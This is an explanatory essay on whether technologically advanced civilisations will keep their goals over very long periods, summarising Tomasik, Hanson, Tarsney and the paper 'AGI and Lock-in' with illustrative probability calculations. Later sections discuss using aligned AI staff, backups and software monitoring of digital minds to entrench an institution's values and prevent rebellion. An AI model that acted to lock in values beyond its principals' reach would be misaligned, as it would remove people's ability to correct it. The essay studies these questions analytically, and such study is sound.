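# Whether technologically advanced civilisations will keep their goals

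## What it means for a civilisation to keep its goals

Goal preservation means preventing changes to what an agent or a society values as an end in itself, except changes it approves of in light of its present goals. Societies have often tried to preserve their values through religions, constitutions and schooling, but their values have still changed. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik asks whether such change will continue indefinitely or whether a technologically advanced civilisation will eventually keep its goals for the long term, meaning thousands to billions of years.

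Whether a civilisation keeps its goals matters to anyone who hopes to influence the far future. Suppose a campaigner persuades her country to protect animals by law. If later generations come to care about entirely different things, her success may last a few centuries and then have no effect that she could have predicted. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) reports in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that one of the most common objections to working on a better future is that the effects of present actions "wash out" in this way. People who raise this objection often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. If they are right about both, someone who cares about the very long run should concentrate on keeping humanity alive and leave its values to later generations.

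### Terms

A goal here means something an agent, institution or society pursues for its own sake. Many authors call this a "value". Saving for a house is not a goal in this sense if the saver would stop once someone gave her a house.

Tomasik's everyday examples of goal preservation are marriage vows, corporate bylaws and mission statements. A couple who want to stay together make vows now in case they later want something else. Goal drift is a change that a person would not have endorsed, judging by their earlier goals. For example, a vegetarian who gave up meat out of concern for animals may find ten years later that the concern has faded. Other changes are endorsed, as when a manager who wants above all to treat her staff fairly learns from a colleague that her idea of fairness left somebody out, and revises it.

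Writers use the term "value drift" differently. *A model of value drift*, a summary of a master's thesis in economics, counts growth in wisdom as drift, along with the erosion of values that people hold dear, whereas *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* uses the term only for a loss of altruistic motivation. If endorsed change does not count as drift, a civilisation could revise its moral opinions for a million years and still have kept its goals, provided it wanted all along to reach better opinions. But it has to be clear whose approval counts, because each generation might endorse the next one's small revision even though the first generation would have rejected the values of the last.

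A shift in influence can change what a group pursues even if nobody in it changes their mind. For example, when the engineers on a company's board retire and salespeople replace them, the company may start to pursue different goals.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible, meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It calls a feature of the future locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. A small-scale example is a country that has built its junctions and cars for driving on the left. The paper defines global value lock-in as a situation in which, for at least millions of years, all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very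 unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

*Here Are The Pathways* applies the term "lock-in" to any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defines it as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's wording because whether a change is possible depends on who is able to make it, which is hard to settle once a civilisation can create beings that do not want to make the change. They concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen.

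A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) adds that the agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The closest everyday comparison is a national government within its own borders. A world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else could be a singleton. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

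A civilisation can have a singleton without keeping its goals, since the citizens of a world republic might vote in new ones every decade. Lock-in can also happen without a singleton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of many independent groups sending settlers into space in different directions, after which global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This would lock in a multipolar world, where several independent powers compete and none can control the rest.

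### Individuals, populations and institutions

In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, sixty want to keep the common as a park, forty want a road across it, and the council does what the majority prefers. Fifteen of the park's supporters then move away, and fifteen newcomers who favour the road take their place. The majority now favours the road, 55 to 45, so the council builds it, even though nobody has changed their mind.

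The goals of individuals, the mix of goals in the population and the goals the council acts on can also change independently in other ways. If ten voters on each side swap opinions, twenty people have new goals but the mix is still 60 to 40. If a new rule restricts the vote to landowners, the council may choose the road even though the residents and their views are the same. And if the common belongs to a trust whose deed requires a park, the trust may keep the park long after most of the town has come to prefer the road. "The civilisation kept its goals" could mean that any one of the three stayed the same, even if the others changed.

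For Tomasik, the difference between individual drift and a shift in influence affects what people alive today can hope to achieve. If the values competing for control stay fixed, a value whose holders have 10% of the world's wealth and power now has an expected future share of roughly 10%. The actual share may vary widely, but a supporter who adds a percentage point today still raises the expected share. That reasoning fails if the values themselves change. If most of today's values are gone in 1,000 years, a percentage point gained today for one of those lost values will give it no influence then.

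An early change to a society's values may have a lasting effect even if those values do not survive unchanged. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines a society whose moral values follow an unbiased random walk, improving or worsening with equal probability in each period. Moving that society from +2 to +3 leaves it one step better off in expectation at every later time, even though it will not stay at +3. The effect disappears if some force pulls values back to a fixed point, or if each new set of values arises independently of the last. Someone trying to improve a society's values therefore doesn't need them to survive unchanged, but goal preservation does require this, and the arithmetic for that test is simple.

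### Why the length of time matters

Suppose that each year brings the same small chance, h, that a goal gives way to another. The goal gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through t years with probability (1 − h)^t, which for small h is very nearly

e^(−ht).

On average the goal lasts 1/h years. The figures below use invented values of h.

| Yearly chance of change (h) | Mean duration | Unchanged after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
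|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.005% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% | practically nil |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.00007% | 1.4 million years | 99.9% | 99.3% | 50% |

A goal with a 0.1% chance of being lost each year would count as a durable tradition by historical standards, but only about one such goal in 20,000 would survive 10,000 years. For a goal to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of losing it must be about 7 in 10 million. Even at that rate, it has practically no chance of lasting a billion years.

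The formula also limits what the historical record can establish. Suppose a value stayed the same through 5,000 years of writing. Even if its yearly chance of change were as high as 0.06%, it would last that long about one time in twenty. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of change would have to be nearly 900 times lower.

In practice h need not stay constant, partly because we may not know its size. Tarsney notes that when nobody knows the rate of some event, each stretch of time without it is evidence that the rate is low, so the effective rate falls over time. With 90% credence on h = 0.1% and 10% on h = 1 in 10 million (again illustrative), the chance of survival over 10,000 years is about 10%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Using the average of the two rates in the formula would give about 0.01%.

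The rate h may also fall over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution does not have to be perfectly stable from the start, because it could first make itself stable for a few decades and then use that time to make itself stable for a few centuries. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If h begins at 0.1% and halves every 500 years, the yearly chances add up to about 0.72 over all future time, and the goal has a 49% chance of never changing. But h could instead rise, for instance if technology makes minds easier to rewrite. A forecast for a million years therefore depends far more on how h changes than on its value today.

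### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Tarsney uses the same exponential to test longtermism, the thesis that what people ought to do now depends mainly on possible effects on the far future, which he takes to start 1,000 years from now. He considers attempts to bring about some lasting state of the world. This could be a set of moral values, though his worked example is the survival of civilisation. An "exogenous nullifying event" is anything that later makes the state of the world independent of the attempt. Examples are a war that destroys the civilisation somebody had saved, and the evolution of a new intelligent species after humanity has died out, since an intelligent civilisation then exists whether or not the attempt succeeded. If these events occur at a constant rate r a year, the probability that the attempt still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt).

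The rate r includes both h, the rate at which a goal is lost, and the ways in which the world might have reached the same goal unaided. A moral reform that would have come a century later anyway makes a difference for only one century, even if the reformed values last for ever.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes yield an expected 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions this raises the probability that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years by only 2 × 10^(−14). If humanity stays on Earth and goes on producing what it does today, about 600,000 units a year, the expected value is roughly

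2 × 10^(−14) × 600,000 ÷ r = 0.000000012 ÷ r.

The long-term option is therefore better only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, or one nullifying event every 80 million years. If civilisation instead spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows roughly with the cube of time, and the threshold rises to about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years.

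Tarsney finds the second threshold plausible but far from certain, and the first extremely demanding. Less pessimistic inputs make both easier to meet. Uncertainty about r also favours the long-term option, because over parts of the range a tenfold cut in r multiplies the option's expected value by 10,000. A one-in-a-thousand credence in space settlement, and a one-in-a-thousand credence that r would then be at most one in a million, are enough to raise that expected value above 47 units. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, though it may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical value. He leaves open whether anyone should act on such probabilities. He also sees some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

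Tarsney's results are less encouraging for people who want to shape values. Later generations can undo a change in social values fairly easily, or make it themselves if the first attempt fails, so he suspects that r may be significantly higher here than for preventing extinction. This is an intuition, and he does not estimate the difference. The two thresholds do not carry over to changing values, since they depend on the size of the benefit and on how much $1 million can achieve. But the exponential also applies to values, and a high enough r would shrink the expected effect of even a very successful moral campaign.

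### Where the positions part

Keeping a goal for a very long time can be feasible without being likely. For example, a family could speak Latin at home for ten generations, but hardly any family will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, but they say they are mostly not estimating how likely this is. They allow that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals its founders could never revise. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists developments that could make early choices persist, including a global concentration of power and widespread space settlement, but he is not very confident they will occur.

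A civilisation could also end up with lasting goals that differ from today's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can hardly leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. Its goals may change many times before that. If, to use invented numbers, the yearly chance of lock-in is 0.01% and the yearly chance of drift is 0.1%, the probability that lock-in comes before the first drift is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.1), about 9%. In the other 91% of cases the society loses its present goals first, and unless it happens to return to them, it ends up preserving different ones. Tomasik finds it plausible that goals might eventually lock in after so much drift that present-day humans would find them almost completely alien.

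There are three positions on what will happen. One is that goals will keep changing, as they have throughout the history of life. Another is that advanced technology can make goals last, so the far future may depend on which goals people choose to fix and when. The third is that, unless a singleton or something like it intervenes, competition will lead goals that help their holders survive and spread to displace the rest. These positions can all be partly right. Technology might make lasting goals feasible while competition keeps anyone from accepting the disadvantages of maintaining them, and goals would then keep changing until the most competitive ones had displaced the others.

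## The case that goals will keep changing

The case that goals will keep changing starts from the fact that they always have. Tomasik and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, both doubt that advanced technology will easily stop this change. Tomasik is unsure how likely lasting goals are. Hanson thinks people may one day coordinate to stop their values from drifting, but he doubts anyone is close to being able to do it.

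### Tomasik's argument from the past

Humans value very different things from their fish ancestors, and Tomasik points out that values have also changed a good deal within centuries. Medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex, religion, gender and race. Early Christians would probably consider many of today's liberal churches heretical. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that even 50 years ago the average person would have found him hopelessly immoral.

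Even if values keep changing, past trends may not show where they are going. Over the past few centuries people have generally become less cruel on purpose and have extended moral concern to more beings, which might suggest that their descendants will be more compassionate still. Tomasik compares this to the reasoning of an imaginary small mammal that could do science 50 million years ago. It finds that mammals' tails have been getting longer ever since the dinosaurs died out (a trend he invented) and concludes that they will keep getting longer indefinitely. The trend would have been almost no help in predicting humans, and growing compassion may matter just as little by the year 1 million.

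He thinks we should by default expect our descendants to differ from us as much as we differ from those mammals, including in their values. Anyone who claims that "this time is different" has the burden of proof. He also mentions the end-of-history illusion, people's tendency to expect much less change in themselves in the future than they have seen in the past.

The story about tails is a better argument against predicting the direction of change than against predicting that change will stop. The forecast that values will keep drifting is also an extrapolation, and it will fail if the causes of past drift disappear. Tomasik allows for this by comparing a civilisation's goals to a golf ball that rolls around at random, perhaps for a long time, and may eventually fall into a hole, where it stays until some outside force knocks it out. If the ball has rolled for hours, holes are probably rare,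 but new ones could still be dug later. New technology might similarly create a way for goals to become fixed that didn't exist before.

People also disagree about how much values have changed so far. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz's account of a debate, Hanson's opponent asks whether human values have changed that much. Hanson answers that they have, on gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology. But in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he concedes that in one sense they have not, since people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter.

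Basic needs such as food and sleep have lasted far longer than any view about religion or marriage, so the past supports different forecasts for different goals. But these needs come from human bodies, and a civilisation of digital minds would lose that source of stability. In any case, people who hope to influence the far future usually care about goals that have been less stable, such as protecting animals or individual freedom.

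Tomasik also appeals to a Copernican principle, the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special position. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, and he thinks it would be very surprising if the values of 21st-century humans were the ones that lasted for billions more.

He finds it "very unclear" how likely long-lasting goal preservation is. He leans towards thinking it is "pretty hard" but allows that clever solutions may exist, so he does not conclude that goals will drift for ever. He also expects much drift before any lasting preservation, and could be right about that even if some civilisation a million years from now found preservation easy.

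### Hanson's three kinds of drift

Hanson's 2018 essay *On Value Drift*, which Tomasik quotes in part, starts from the premise that events in any part of the universe are determined by what the actors there want, how much power each has, and what the physical world allows.

Actors' values can change in two ways. Internal drift happens within a single mind, as when someone who was ambitious at twenty cares mostly about her family at fifty. Cultural drift happens when people's values change together, as when a whole generation comes to find duelling absurd. A civilisation's goals can also change through influence drift, in which power changes hands, partly by chance, while everyone's values stay the same.

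Hanson thinks that past drift looks like a random walk, and he sees no obvious limit to how far it could go. The typical distance from the start of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 10 steps after 100 steps and about 100 after 10,000. A simple random walk on a line or a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but the chance of return falls to about 34% in three dimensions and about 10% in six. Values can surely vary in more than six ways, so a society whose values drifted at random would probably never return to its original ones. However, this assumes that nothing pulls values back. If human nature does, values may keep changing for ever without moving very far from where they started.

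Hanson accepts that AIs with protected values might undergo much less internal and cultural drift than humans do. Engineers might protect an AI's values by keeping the parts that encode them small and separate, storing several copies of those parts and shielding them from changes elsewhere in the system. But he expects the values of AIs as a whole to keep drifting because of influence drift and competition.

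Influence drift alone could change a civilisation's goals. In a hypothetical example, two groups of AIs have perfectly protected values, and one holds 10% of all power while the other holds 90%. Every ten years, a coin toss decides which group gains one percentage point from the other. The weaker group's expected share stays at 10%, but its actual share drifts until one group holds all the power. This takes 900 tosses, or 9,000 years, on average, and the weaker group has a 10% chance of winning. The civilisation could therefore end up with the goals of the group that began with a tenth of the power, even though no AI's values changed.

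In this example the drift also ends once one group holds all the power. Influence drift can change the proportions of existing values or eliminate some of them, but it cannot create new ones. Change can continue only if new values appear, for example through AIs whose protection is imperfect or newly created minds with different goals. If protection were perfect and universal, influence drift would eventually leave a single set of lasting goals, and which set remained would depend on luck. Competition, unlike luck, would consistently favour some values over others.

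Hanson does not see AI as the main reason to worry about drift. Human culture already allows a very wide range of values, and genetic engineering or direct changes to emulated brains could widen it further. Other AIs could in principle have any values, but he expects them at first to take on roles close to those humans have had. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he agrees with most of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* but disagrees about its main concern, value lock-in.

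He also questions whether a society needs to keep its values fixed. People mostly keep the peace through norms and laws rather than by sharing all the same values, and the notes from Foresight Institute describe this as probably the more robust strategy in the long run. Two neighbours can respect the same property line while disagreeing about religion, and so can their grandchildren. Such rules might protect people from the worst effects of drift, but they would not help someone who wanted her particular goals to shape the far future. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* discusses Hanson's later worry that cultural drift can make a society less able to sustain itself.

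### Goals with no single location

Engineers would have to know which parts of an AI encode its values to protect them in the way Hanson describes. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* (2017), he argues that these parts become harder to isolate as systems get larger and more complex, because a great many parts then influence what the system does. He also thinks that values are generally harder to preserve over time in larger systems.

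For example, how a company treats its customers depends on its pay rules, its software, whom it hires and what managers praise. Even if the directors never changed the mission statement, the company might treat its customers quite differently after a few years of small changes to everything else.

Something similar may be true of a single mind. Tomasik describes human brains as collections of competing impulses and modules whose relative strengths rise and fall. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) that the values of humans and other animals lie partly in explicit representations of value and partly in how they represent what is possible. For instance, a lifelong vegetarian may never consider the steak on a menu because she doesn't see it as one of her options. Somebody who wanted to preserve her values would have to preserve that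 way of seeing menus as well as any principle she could state.

If goals are spread through a system in this way, keeping them fixed means keeping nearly the whole system fixed. But much of the system has to change for it to learn facts and deal with new situations. Its owners then have to choose between freezing the system, which makes it less competent, and accepting some risk that its goals will change as it learns.

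Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AGI might store its values in this way, but think that an institution could work around the problem. It could store a copy of a whole digital mind without knowing where that mind keeps its goals, and start up a fresh copy whenever it needed a judgement that later experience had not affected. This answers the argument that goals without a location cannot be stored. The fresh copy would still have to learn about the situation it was judging, so this would reduce the risk from learning but not remove it.

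Copying also works better for a mind than for a society. Tomasik thinks future AGI may be a society of interacting parts that each pursue their own aims, while the society has no goal of its own. He considers this plausible because ecosystems, economies and brains work roughly this way. Even if the members formed a world government, its values would keep changing as the make-up of the society changed.

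The government could try to give every member the same goals. Totalitarian states have attempted something like this, with what Tomasik calls moderate but fleeting success. He thinks it might work better on digital minds, since a government could edit out rebellious impulses and use software to monitor constantly for rebellion. People already have complete control over most computers, apart from malware and serious bugs. But he expects erratic behaviour to become more common as software learns more of its goals rather than having programmers write them in.

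Another possibility is to have a human approve every important decision. Tomasik argues that it would be hard to give an AGI precisely the motivation to keep a human around and consult her, and that the human might not understand enough to answer sensibly. Voters already struggle to judge which policies would produce the results they want. A person supervising a galaxy of extremely fast computers would be in a far worse position, so her approval might do little to keep the civilisation's goals close to hers.

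Hanson generalises from existing complex systems, and he does not measure how quickly values change in systems of different sizes. Few companies or states have made preserving their original values their overriding purpose. His argument gives good reason to expect that a large, complex civilisation will not keep its goals by default, but it is weaker evidence about one that makes every effort to keep them.

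### Goals that are easy to edit

Although human values have drifted, some core principles appear in all cultures. Tomasik suggests that this is partly because people's brains are similar, evolve slowly and cannot change their whole structure at once. Digital minds would not be limited in this way. A company can change how every copy of a program behaves with one overnight update, and it might be able to change the goals of digital minds almost as quickly. He argues that AGI could speed up drift unless people work hard to preserve goals.

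The same ease of editing would help anyone who wanted to keep goals fixed. Tomasik thinks societies' values have drifted partly because humans cannot make exact copies of themselves or return their brains to earlier states. Digital minds could do both, so if a mind's goals changed by accident, its owner could compare it with an older copy and restore the original.

Digital technology would therefore remove one cause of drift and one of the things that has slowed it. The overall effect would depend on who could edit minds and what they wanted. A single authority that controlled all editing and wanted stability could undo every change. If millions of owners could each edit their own AIs, and gained by doing so, goals might change faster than they ever have. Hanson's point about the range of human culture also suggests that the difference from today may be smaller than it looks, because upbringing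 and persuasion already change human values a great deal.

### Why past governments did not last

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments have not been stable and argues that each may matter less in future. It aims only to show that past instability is not strong evidence that stability is impossible.

Many states have fallen to foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a society without defeating it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was fairly isolated, but its government adopted them again after an American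 fleet arrived in 1853.

A world government would remove this cause, at least until it met an alien civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. They add that the technology for it is recent, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence that it is infeasible. That seems right, but it is harder to say whether existing powers would agree to a world government, since technology could make one easier to run without making them more willing to set it up. Tomasik notes that other states may band together against a country that looks likely to dominate them, though they may also decide to join it.

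Ageing and death cause instability because new leaders and new generations bring new views. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, since most dictators presumably lose power in some other way before old age can remove them, while each succession in a regime that outlives its leaders is a chance to change course.

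Medicine might one day stop people from ageing. AGI systems would not age, and having copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. Given AGI, death therefore seems the easiest cause of changing goals to remove. But ending death would only prevent the changes that come from succession. People also change their values during their lives, as Hanson points out, and a ruler who lived for 10,000 years would have a great deal of time to do so.

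New technology can also favour new values. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people have invented all major technologies. It might end sooner if one coalition became so powerful that no invention could let a rival with different values overtake it.

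Technological maturity may be a long way off, and values could change many times before then. A dominant coalition might form sooner, but its dominance would mainly protect it from rivals. Its own members could still be persuaded to change their views, as some Catholics, including rulers, were when Protestantism spread. To prevent that, the coalition would have to rely on minds whose goals did not change, or stop its members from encountering ideas that might change their goals.

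Governments have also fallen to rebellion from within. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish two kinds of successful revolt. Some succeed because soldiers or other essential supporters join in or stand aside, and others succeed even though the government's supporters oppose them. If AI systems that shared the government's goals did all the essential work, no soldiers could change sides. If the government was also far stronger than its population, other rebels would have no realistic chance.

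This depends on solving the alignment problem, which means learning how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has done this yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a government would need to solve only a relatively easy version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant government could ban rival systems and test its own for as long as it liked. This makes a solution more plausible only for a government that is already dominant, not for one that still has competitors and has to move quickly.

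Some of the four causes are therefore easier to remove than others. AGI would largely deal with ageing. To remove the other three, a civilisation would probably need some combination of a single dominant power, AI that reliably shares its goals and an end to major inventions. Achieving one of these would make the others easier, since a dominant power could take more care over its AI, and reliable AI would help it stay dominant. A civilisation that achieved none of them would remain exposed to most of what destroyed earlier states.

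Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that their list is complete, and over very long periods even rare causes matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four causes gives a government a 0.2% chance of falling each year and that all other causes together add 0.01%. The government would last about 120 years on average. Removing the four causes would raise the average to 10,000 years, still far short of a million years. The remaining 0.01% would be hard to estimate from history, because almost every government would have fallen to one of the more common causes first.

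The list also explains why governments fall, which is only part of why values change. Britain has had a monarch continuously since 1660, yet its people have changed their minds about slavery, religion and the position of women. Invasions and coups explain little of this. New generations, new technology, argument, imitation and fashion may explain more. Changes of this kind would horrify Tomasik's medieval peasants. A government safe from invasion and rebellion would still have to prevent such changes to keep its people's values the same.

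### Whether the present is an exception

The result of the Copernican argument depends on which larger group 21st-century humans are compared with. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or roughly 12,000 generations of 25 years each. If exactly one of those generations will have its values preserved, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance that it is ours is 1 in 12,000. If the group includes only the 200 or so generations since the invention of writing, the chance rises to 1 in 200.

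Tomasik compares us with all the forms of life that have existed on Earth, which makes the chance that our values will last much smaller still. But most of those forms of life, such as fish, could not have tried to preserve their values. The most relevant comparison would be with civilisations able to store a goal exactly in digital minds that never age. No earlier generation on Earth could do this, so Earth's history provides no track record for such civilisations.

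Tomasik gives a second version of the argument that avoids some of this difficulty. People who believe they are special are usually wrong. Somebody who thinks she is the smartest person alive is almost certainly mistaken, and perhaps so are people who think their values will last for ever. This version uses a better comparison because it includes only people who have made similar claims. Such claims, like that of the founders of the "Thousand-Year Reich", have a poor record.

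Even so, the strength of the argument depends on what evidence people have. People who believe they have won the lottery are nearly always wrong if they are going by a hunch, but nearly always right if they have checked their ticket. Suppose the chance that the present generation is the exception starts at 1 in 12,000, and new evidence is 1,000 times more likely if it is the exception than if it isn't. The chance then rises to about 1 in 13. So only very strong evidence could overcome the Copernican argument.

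MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives some reasons to think the present is unusual. It compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post about the book, says the book makes the contentious claims that society is relatively plastic at present, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". A technological reason to think the present is unusual is that people alive today may live to see AGI and, with it, a way to store goals exactly, which no earlier generation had.

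If AGI arrives soon, this century will be unlike any before it. That would be a good reason to drop the figure of 1 in 12,000, which assumes that no generation is special. But it would not show that people alive today will fix their civilisation's goals, because AGI could exist for thousands of years before anyone agreed to use it for that. Even if they did fix them, most of today's values would be abandoned, because many of those values conflict and a civilisation that settled on one set would have to give up most of the rest. A person who expects her own values to last therefore needs evidence about those values in particular, as well as evidence that she lives at an unusual time.

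The Copernican argument also has no bearing on whether goals will ever stop changing. The 21st century will not have been special whether a civilisation settles on its goals a million years from now or never does. The argument is a reason to expect much drift before any goals last. Tomasik's view that goals are hard to preserve has to rest on the difficulties of preserving them.

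## The case that advanced technology can make goals last

People who wanted their goals to outlast them have always faced the same obstacles. They died, they could write down only part of what they wanted, and they had to rely on successors with wishes of their own. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would allow an institution to overcome these obstacles. It could store its goal in great detail, keep copies in many places and correct any errors in them. AI systems that shared the goal could do all its essential work. If the institution were also far stronger than everyone else, it could stop rivals from forming.

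Parts of this argument are older. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, reviewed reasons for and against thinking that lock-in is technically feasible. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, relied on those notes for the claim that digital error correction could make a society extremely stable. He called lock-in one of the less developed parts of his essay series and said he was far from confident about it.

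### Storing a goal in detail

Writing lets people influence the world long after they die, but a text records only a small part of what its author thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about embryo research, for example. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a stored mind could answer such questions. If scientists learned to make whole-brain emulations (working digital copies of particular people's brains), later generations could put a new dilemma to a founder who had died 10,000 years earlier.

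If emulation proved too hard, the founders could train an AI instead. It might discuss difficult cases with them at length and keep a huge amount of information about them, which it could use to predict what they would have thought. An institution could preserve many different goals this way, such as making all major decisions democratically, honouring a particular religion or always doing what a certain group of people would have wanted.

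A newly trained AI might misunderstand its founders' values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't think the match has to be exact, because the alternative is to rely on many human generations, each of which passes on its values imperfectly. If, for example, each generation kept 99% of the values it received, an AI that captured only 90% of the founders' values but never lost any more would be more faithful to them than the human line after 11 generations, or about 275 years. But some values matter more than others, and an AI that misunderstood a central one would preserve that mistake along with everything else.

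Emulations would start with the right values, but people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a founder would want its own happiness, and the copies might come into conflict. Human values also change as people age and respond to social pressure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore expect newly designed AI to give founders more control.

### Correcting errors

A stored mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, or bits, and faulty hardware or stray radiation occasionally changes one of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong after some period, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

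3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies reduces it by a factor of nearly 30.

The copies also need regular repair. If a computer resets all three copies to the majority at the end of each period, the majority has about a 3% chance of being wrong after 100 periods. Without repairs, errors build up separately in each copy, and that chance rises to about 40%. Keeping a goal for a billion years takes a civilisation that runs its computers continuously and replaces them as they wear out, since a disk left in a vault would not be repaired.

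Real computers make far fewer errors. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. One author took an error rate for ordinary computer memory from an online forum, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed a daily majority vote among the copies. With a single copy, a given bit would have a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged. With three copies, almost every bit would survive, but a million or more of the petabyte's bits would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving.

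Voting within one computer does not help if an earthquake destroys the computer or somebody deletes the wrong file. The author therefore added backups at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and assumed that engineers would replace a lost backup within a day. Under these assumptions, the chance that the data would survive for a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

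The reader wondered whether a civilisation that gave 96% of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that backing up every bit this way would be a heavy burden, but that protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage. He also thought random errors might weaken a civilisation much as cancer weakens a body, so even rivals that did not care about preserving their values would want to prevent such errors.

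Errors can also occur while a mind is thinking. To correct them, engineers can break a computation into parts, run several copies of each part on separate machines and pass on the most common result. A longer computation has more chances to go wrong, but the chance of error at each step falls exponentially with the number of copies, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. In the 1% example, ten more copies would be enough for a computation more than ten million times as long.

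These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If an event that corrupts every copy at once occurs in one period in 10,000, the chance of failure in each period is at least 0.01% however many copies there are, which is ten times the figure for five copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that no way of storing data within a computer could survive a meteor strike, and they rely on distant backups to make it unlikely that one disaster destroys every copy.

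Distance does not help against a flaw that all the copies have from the start. Another reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation devoted to producing happiness, whose AIs come across a convincing argument for a more efficient method. The argument exploits a flaw in the way they all reason, and the new method produces something other than happiness. Every copy would vote for the new method. The reply conceded that when civilisations keep thinking about their values, the reliability of that thinking is an open question. They could have many people and AIs review each argument. They could also stop their AIs from doing anything that resembled philosophy, but the reply called this a bad idea.

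### Loyal AI staff

A stored goal has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Institutions today depend on people who also want safety, status and time with their families. With AGI, an institution could have AI systems do everything it needs to survive, from producing energy to commanding its army.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count an AI system as aligned with an institution's goal if it is at least as good at pursuing that goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human, and if any failures are accidents. An aligned system might misjudge next year's harvest, but it would never plot against the institution. They argue that an institution with backups of everything important could recover from accidents, so aligned systems would be very unlikely to bring it down.

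Proponents expect that AI staff could eventually be more reliable than human staff. Engineers could design systems with no competing desires, test copies of them in simulated crises and perhaps read their intentions directly. Human institutions are already fairly stable even when their staff don't share their goals. For example, a clerk who doesn't care about the tax office still collects taxes. AI staff that shared an institution's goals from the start should make it more stable, provided engineers have solved the alignment problem.

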